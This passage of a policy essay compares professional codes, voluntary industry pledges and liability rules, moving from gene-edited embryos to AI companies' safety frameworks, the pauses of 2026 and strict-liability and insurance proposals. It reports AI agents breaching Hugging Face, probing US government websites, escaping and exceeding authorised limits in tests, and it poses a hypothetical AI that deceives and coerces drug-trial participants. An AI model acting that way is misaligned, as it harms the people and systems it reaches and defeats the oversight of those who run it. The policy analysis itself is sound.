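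He Jiankui's case provides little evidence about whether the fear of prison deters people, because he probably did not expect to be imprisoned. No Chinese criminal statute mentioned gene-edited embryos, so prosecutors had to use a general offence usually aimed at unlicensed doctors. He had also hired a publicist and recorded videos about the twins, which suggests that he expected admiration.

China then made the law much clearer, so scientists can no longer claim that the legal position is uncertain. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones, though the law does not define a serious case. Prosecutors do not have to wait for a child to be born or show that editing harmed it.

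### Whether prison deterred others

In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, even though He Jiankui had already lost his job and scientists around the world had condemned him. Rebrikov later turned to couples who carried a mutation that causes deafness. In October 2019 Russia's health ministry said that such work was premature, and Rebrikov said he would not implant an embryo without official permission. He is not known to have gone ahead.

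The court did not sentence He Jiankui to prison until two months after the Russian ministry's statement, so the sentence does not explain this. Rebrikov may still have feared prosecution, since Chinese police were already investigating He Jiankui. The simpler explanation is that Rebrikov needed approval and did not get it.

The births also drew interest from people who wanted to edit embryos themselves. According to William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford University, a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to He Jiankui within days of his announcement to ask for training in the technique. Since 2025 at least two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, have openly pursued embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025 and promised not to proceed unless it could show that the method was safe. A founder of Manhattan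 Genomics was once married to He Jiankui. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

Chinese law does not reach these companies, but American law restricts them. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would create gene-edited babies. A company that ran such a trial without permission would probably break the same food and drug law under which John Park, the supermarket president, was convicted. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Looking abroad would make sense for a company that took the law seriously but did not expect professional disapproval to ruin it.

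He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research. In 2023 he proposed new experiments on mouse embryos and on human embryos that could not develop into a baby, and said he would not start a pregnancy. This is consistent with his punishment having deterred him. But the authorities also watch him closely, and few clinics would work with him in secret, so he may have had no opportunity to reoffend.

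### Code, law and disgrace

The order of events helps a little to separate these influences. Between 2015 and November 2018, when researchers faced a professional norm and mostly vague legal threats, one group is known to have broken the norm. The code may have restrained many others, but most geneticists probably had no wish to edit a baby, and many countries had outlawed the practice before the summit met. Nobody knows how many people would have tried it without the 2015 statement.

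The threat of disgrace became vivid at the end of 2018, but Rebrikov's announcement seven months later suggests that it was not enough to deter scientists by itself. The threat also seems to have faded, since investors were willing to fund embryo editing in 2025 even though several gene therapy organisations had called that May for a ten-year moratorium. But disgrace could still influence the universities, hospitals and journals that scientists depend on, including those that would never break the rule themselves.

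Requiring official permission had the clearest effect. Rebrikov waited for a ministry's approval, and the American companies could not get a trial approved at home. We can't tell how much the Chinese prison sentence added, because by the time the new law took effect, hospitals were more alert and researchers knew what had happened to He Jiankui. Some breaches may also be unknown, since a clinic that learned from his case might edit an embryo in secret.

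### An experiment with software developers

Both cases leave open whether a code can influence people just by reminding them of their duties. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society for people who work in computing, and its code includes duties to avoid harm and be honest.

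The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and chose what to do. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code, and found no effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

The study could have missed a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the control group chose the ethical answer to a question, the researchers could have reliably detected an effect only if the code changed the answers of roughly a fifth of participants or more. The problems were also hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by choosing the ethical answer. A code might matter more in a real dispute, where an engineer who wants to delay a release can point to a rule that the whole profession accepts. The experiment does show that companies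 should not expect much from asking employees to read a code once. It did not test several years of training or the threat of losing a professional licence, which software developers generally do not need.

### Conditions for an effective code

Some codes seem to have done better. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so operators did not lose customers by being careful. It also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case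 ordered a shutdown.

Rees's conclusion is hard to test because nearly all the operators joined, leaving no comparable group of outsiders, and serious nuclear accidents are rare. But it fits the evidence from the chemical industry, where no regulator was ready to act on a bad report about a member from the association. King concludes that effective codes need sanctions, impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise the rules. The disappointing results of certification suggest that the checks also have to cover outcomes or specific precautions, not just whether a management system exists.

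Members' self-interest also affects how well a voluntary code works. Responsible Care probably had the most effect where members stood to gain from safer plants, and the least where compliance cost money and mainly benefited other people. Companies would therefore have little self-interested reason to follow a code that requires an expensive precaution against a catastrophe their managers consider remote.

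*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on someone enforcing the code against the minority that would otherwise take advantage of it. How much damage that minority can do depends on the kind of harm. Pollution adds up across companies, so a code that persuaded nine in ten to cut emissions would do a lot of good even if the tenth ignored it. But one willing team was enough to produce gene-edited babies, and one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophic AI accident.

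## Safety promises by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have made safety promises since 2023, some jointly at a government's request and some on their own. These promises resemble the chemical industry's code but are harder to evaluate, because no government publishes figures on how safely developers work. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and from what they did in 2026, when keeping their models under control became expensive.

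### Three joint pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their most powerful new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and report what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

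In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The written terms were stricter than those of earlier promises. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own limits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 12 companies that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the original signatories had not done what they promised.

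The third joint pledge came on 29 September 2026, after a summer of intrusions by AI agents. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor will check that these controls work. A board committee will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

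The accord leaves a lot to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord is not a law, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sees the accord as a move in the opposite direction. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

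The table compares the joint pledges with the best-known policy that a company wrote for itself.

| Pledge | Central promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect their weights and report publicly | Nobody | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a risk framework and build nothing that exceeds its limits | Mainly the company | No set penalty |
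| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | Have specified safeguards ready before training or releasing dangerous models | Company officers and the board; an outsider reviews procedures about once a year | Internal correction |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the committee | The company fixes the problem |

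A company that breaks a public promise could still face a suit for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI. But a court would have to decide what the company had promised, and many of these pledges are vague.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

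The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which all scored above 70%. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The rest scored between 37% and 67%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% (the paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure) and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, but every company published what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. The chemical industry's code likewise seemed to work best when members gained from following it.

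A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The scores are generous in other respects. Eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking, which could account for as many as 32 of the roughly 256 points awarded.

The bigger limitation is that the scores do not show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care over several years, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

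### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the major change, matched levels of capability with safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic would need strong protection against misuse and enough security to stop criminal groups from stealing the weights. If it could not provide even temporary measures of the same strength, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

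Anthropic included an exception in a footnote. It might lower its own requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. The original policy had mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency".

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, as long as its board approved and consulted an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A version history, Anthropic (2026), records the changes. In 2024 the company admitted several small lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it activated the stronger safeguards for the first time. That month it also excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what those safeguards had to prevent,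 arguing that the dangers in question did not justify such protection. Each change may have been reasonable, but a company that can adjust a requirement as the deadline approaches is under less pressure to meet it.

Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests and answers because the policy required them.

### The 2026 version

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the existing safeguards but dropped the general promise not to train or release a model without adequate protection. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes strong security against hackers working for governments.

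The company still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
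- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

If Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor, neither condition applies. This is probably when a pause would hurt the company most, and also when outsiders would have good reason to want restraint.

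In exchange, Anthropic promises to disclose more. It will publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. It will also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". An outside expert has to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4) also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the two above, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

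### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It had found danger levels much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The federal government had done little about safety, and future models would need some security measures that one company could not achieve alone. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

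Its main argument is that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Severe criminal penalties create a similar temptation to hide near misses.

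Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make future agreements harder to reach, among companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast". Neither thinks Anthropic should have kept a promise it considered unworkable, but they think it should face consequences for having made one. Mowshowitz also notes that the change goes much further than the old footnote, because Anthropic may now reach a dangerous level before anyone else does.

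Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is a loss of trust. Anthropic evidently judged that losing trust would harm it less than keeping its promise to pause, even though it had not yet needed to pause and the promise already had an exception in case rivals were careless. A code that relies on reputation is weak if a company that values its reputation for safety makes that choice.

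### A model of the race

Anthropic's argument about competitors resembles a problem that *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models mathematically. In the model, developers race for supremacy in some area of AI and can either act safely or take risks. They can also make a binding agreement to act safely. Developers who break the agreement face a sanction from the other developers or from an institution, but those who never signed do not.

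A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the sanction matters. Two equally skilled companies are racing for a $100bn prize. Safety work takes time, so a careful company always loses to a careless one. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careless winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows what one company can expect to gain.

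| The company's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $50bn | $0 |
| Careless | $70bn | $35bn |
| Careless after signing, with a $40bn penalty | $30bn | −$5bn |

Without an agreement, each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore careless and can expect $35bn each, although each could have had $50bn if both had been careful.

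Suppose the companies now promise each other to be careful but attach no penalty. The first two rows still apply, so both break the promise. With a $40bn penalty for breaking it, a company that has signed does better by being careful, whatever the other does. A $25bn penalty would work only if each company trusted the other to keep its word. Against a careful rival, a careless company would get $45bn after the penalty, less than the $50bn it would get by being careful. Against a careless rival, it would still get $10bn by being careless and nothing by being careful.

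Both companies have a reason to sign an agreement that binds them only if both sign. A company that refuses avoids the penalty, but it cannot take advantage of a careful rival, because the rival is then free to race too.

Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments with sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered. Penalising all risk-taking, including by developers who had promised nothing, could make society worse off. This supports letting developers choose whether to commit, but only if somebody punishes those who break their commitments.

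Real developers have less reason to sign an agreement than the companies in the example, where a disaster harms only the company that causes it. If most of the victims were outsiders, two companies might both prefer to race. There are also more than two developers, and one that stays out could win while the others are careful. An agreement works only if someone can detect cheating and the cheater can pay the penalty.

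Anthropic's new policy goes part of the way towards such an agreement, because one of its promises depends on how careful Anthropic's competitors are, but no company faces a penalty. Anthropic is right that a careful company can lose to a careless one, but that is at least as good a reason to add a penalty as to drop a promise. Williams and Freund similarly argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

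### The pauses of 2026

Developers did stop work several times in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

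Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

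| Decision | Apparent trigger | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra | Possible critical hacking ability | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses some training and delays its largest run | The Hugging Face breach | Not clearly |
| Anthropic halts tests and pauses riskier training | Intrusions during its own tests | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses work that involves tools | Further incidents with its agents | Not clearly |
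| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Unclear |

The first decision is the best evidence that a promise worked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, already called for safeguards during the development of a model with critical abilities. But the decision came less than a month after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company might have been just as cautious without the framework.

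Most of the other decisions came after something had gone wrong, and pressure from state governments was also growing. Because the incidents also raised the possibility of lawsuits, the effects of the two cannot be separated. Anthropic's revised policy allowed the company to pause but apparently did not require it to.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on a test result before release. But commercial interest may be enough to explain the decision, since companies that buy AI agents would not want one that exceeds its instructions. Withholding a model also does not address the risks of using it inside the company, where the summer's breaches began.

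These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped important work for weeks and still began releasing Astra on 3 September. But pausing for a few weeks while a major rival is also holding back is much easier than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised. Pausing only after an incident is also too late to prevent it, which matters more when the incident is a catastrophe than when it is a minor break-in.

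### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within a company), coordination among developers, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

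No earlier promise required this, and it came two months after the Hugging Face breach. Still, it is a good example of one company's pledge prompting another's. It also addresses a real weakness. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic otherwise grades "its own homework", and an evaluator inside the company could see a failed test or an ignored warning that would never appear in a published report.

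In the race model's terms, evaluators make cheating easier to detect but do not add a penalty for it. They could put pressure on a company mainly by publicizing what they found, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent that. They would also need the company's permission to keep working there, so an evaluator who expected to lose access after a harsh report might write a milder one.

### The case for private governance

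Companies can adopt and revise voluntary promises more quickly than legislatures can pass laws. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while Congress passed no general law on frontier AI safety. But a company can also remove a safeguard as quickly as it added one. A legislature that wanted to repeal a duty to pause would at least have to debate it in public.

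Van der Merwe and colleagues found that developers know more about their models than regulators do. Developers can test precautions and learn which ones work before a government makes any compulsory. But Anthropic's difficulty in measuring biological risk shows that expertise inside the company is also limited, and the people who know the most often have a financial interest in going ahead.

The strongest argument for voluntary promises by companies is that they can eventually become law, with penalties for breaking them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI later drew on the same approach. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but Williams and Freund also describe these company frameworks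 as a foundation for the new rules.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each developer writes most of its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal duties. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore carry no penalty under such laws.

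## Civil liability and compulsory insurance

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer whether or not the company promised to be careful. They do not need a prosecutor, and they only have to show that their account is more likely true than not, though even that can be hard against a frontier developer.

### What a victim must prove today

In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates the first requirement with a road accident. When an SUV hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should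 have released the model at all. If a criminal got around standard safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, Weil thinks the victims would probably lose, even if the developer's engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

AI developers may be liable for negligence even if they follow industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a US case from 1932 in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A jury could likewise decide that the AI industry's usual safeguards were unreasonably weak. But the victim would still have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model.

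If a criminal used the model, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to accept this argument only when the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for a company to claim after publicly warning about it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, so the outcome could vary by state.

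Product liability lets people sue over a defective product, in some states without proving carelessness. Few courts have decided whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer so far is that it does not, unless it is part of a physical object. Even if a court treated a model as a product, the victim would usually have to prove a defect in a system that its makers do not fully understand.

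### Weil's proposal

Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems like the storage of explosives, as an uncommon activity that remains very dangerous even when everyone is careful. A legislature could also require courts to do so. Weil also expects strict liability to encourage research into new safeguards, because a company that followed established practice would still have to pay for accidents.

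Strict liability alone would not deter the largest harms because the company responsible may be unable to pay the full damages (the judgment-proof problem). Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an accident looks like a near miss for something much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The company would compensate them for their injuries and also pay punitive damages for releasing a system that might have caused a catastrophe.

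Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $20m of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200,000 from the accident and $10m from the catastrophe. The developer could not pay for the catastrophe, so ordinary strict liability makes it bear little more than the $200,000. The developer would not spend $3m on a precaution that halved both risks, even though that would reduce the world's expected loss by $5.1m.

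A court can make the developer pay for the other $10m only through accidents that the developer survives. These follow one release in a hundred, so the court must award $1bn in punitive damages for each one ($10m divided by 1%). The precaution then saves the developer $5.1m in expected payments, so it is worth buying.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives an example that does not divide the expected loss by the probability of the accident that leads to the award. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2bn. Weil would award each patient an extra $20m, or $2bn in total. That makes the developer bear the full risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If it had a 1% chance, the developer's expected payment would be just $20m, and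 the court would have to award $200bn to raise it to $2bn.

The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) avoids this problem by dividing by the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. But Weil suggests that courts could instead use the harm the system has actually caused, which would bring the problem back.

### Precautions that reduce both risks

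A developer facing $1bn in damages for each accident will look for the cheapest way to avoid accidents, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Weil's formula therefore includes an elasticity. If precautions that halve the harm from an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Courts would award more for accidents with a higher elasticity.

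Suppose the 1% chance in the example consists of two equally likely accidents. In one, the model deceives the people supervising it, and the elasticity is 1. In the other, it recommends a wrong drug dose because of faulty data, and the elasticity is 0.2. Under the formula, punitive damages would be about $1.67bn for the deception and $0.33bn for the dosing error, and the developer's expected bill would still be $10m. The table compares this with a flat $1bn for either accident, assuming the developer takes the damages for each accident as fixed.

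| Precaution | Fall in the expected loss from catastrophe | Developer's saving with flat damages | Developer's saving with Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves deception | $5m | $2.5m | $4.2m |
| Halves dosing errors | $1m | $2.5m | $0.8m |

With flat damages, the developer gains equally from either precaution and would probably start with the cheaper one. With Weil's formula, it gains five times as much from reducing deception, which also reduces the risk of catastrophe five times as much as the other precaution does.

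### Who would estimate the risk

Weil hopes that organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, would help estimate the chance of catastrophe. For each way a model might cause one, they would test whether the model was capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. The sum of these risks would be a minimum estimate, since nobody can test for dangers they have not thought of. At trial, each side would call its own experts, and the jury would have to choose a figure for the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or releasing the model.

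The award depends heavily on that estimate. If the jury in the example put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the punitive damages would rise from $1bn to $100bn. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least a factor of 100.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Weil argues that juries do not need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average payment they expect. His argument holds only if the company can pay what juries award. Bankruptcy limits what a company pays when an award is far too high, so those awards cannot fully offset the ones that are far too low. Juries that are unbiased but inaccurate would therefore make developers pay too little on average.

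Weil also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risk when they write safety rules, before an accident has provided any evidence about it. That is true of a rule that might block the release of a valuable model. But a regulator can require a cheap containment test without knowing whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million, because the test is worthwhile either way.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages would rise with the number of danger signs an accident showed. Developers could predict the damages more easily, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks juries would still need to use their judgement. For example, it is hard to say whether a system that can partly improve itself shows one of the danger signs.

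### Compulsory insurance

Damages do little to restrain executives who do not believe their model is dangerous. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough money to cover the risk. The insurer would be risking its own money, so it would probably examine the model more sceptically than the people who built it. A regulator would set the amount of cover instead of deciding whether to allow the release.

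Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to max out at about $10bn, roughly enough to compensate for 1,000 deaths. Beyond that limit, an insurer, like a bankrupt developer, has no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills 2,000 people or two million. Compulsory insurance therefore works better combined with punitive damages, which turn a remote catastrophe into a $1bn claim that an insurer might really face. But California and New York generally forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

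Insurers also lack data, since they normally base premiums on past claims and nobody has yet claimed for an AI catastrophe. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some of their policies. If no insurer would cover a model, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it.

Weil sees that as a reasonable outcome for a developer that cannot persuade anyone its model is safe. But an insurer might also refuse to cover a harmless model because it cannot distinguish it from a dangerous one. Better tests would help, and legislators could require a modest amount of cover at first and raise it as insurers gained experience.

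### Insurance for nuclear accidents

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60m per plant, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability.

Under the current system, each large plant carries about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the extra cost, up to a limit of more than $150m per reactor. Together these two layers provide about $16bn. Operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation for victims.

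No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. Insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US nuclear plant. By contrast, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost around $190bn, more than ten times the American cap. Price-Anderson made nuclear accidents insurable by limiting what insurers and operators could lose, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not reduce the danger. Victims and taxpayers bear any costs above the cap.

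The shared layer could be useful for AI, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others work. This may have helped the nuclear industry's inspection institute get its members to comply. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers each promised $10bn, the total would be only $50bn. An AI catastrophe might also ruin all five if customers and investors abandoned the industry.

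Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent disasters, since a company has no reason to spend money avoiding harm above the cap. He adds that the country does not depend on liability to make nuclear plants safe because regulators know how to do that, whereas nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe.

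Kierans and colleagues are more favourable to liability caps, which they suggest could encourage developers to adopt safety practices certified by a federal body. The value of this arrangement would depend on how demanding the certification was. In the chemical industry, certification of management systems had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, so a cap granted on similar terms might weaken deterrence with little improvement in safety.

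### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would impose uncapped strict liability. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), this liability would apply when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1bn of property damage. A single event or a series of events over 12 months could reach the threshold. The bill covers only general-purpose models that are capable of such harm and were trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

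Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the harm, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. The bill would protect universities and businesses that only use a model, and would cancel contracts that make them cover the developer's losses.

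This would remove most of the difficulties victims now face in proving their claims. It is a weaker deterrent than Weil's proposal because it applies only to a catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay. The institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages for near misses. Existing law would still govern an accident that killed 20 people, even if it had nearly killed a million.

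### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill took the opposite approach. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and Cutinello described it in The Daily Line as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for the exemption, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol until it released the model. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

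Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage. The AI model also had to have either helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The model bill has a similar threshold, so the same disaster could make a developer liable without proof of fault under one law and protect it from a negligence claim under the other.

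The shield would also have had a perverse effect near the threshold. A negligent developer could have owed damages to every victim's family if its AI agent had killed 99 people, but nothing if it had killed 100. A company can pay for many disasters above $1bn, though supporters of the shield could argue that none can pay for the largest. They could also argue that the shield would encourage developers to publish their safety plans, but each developer would have written its own protocol.

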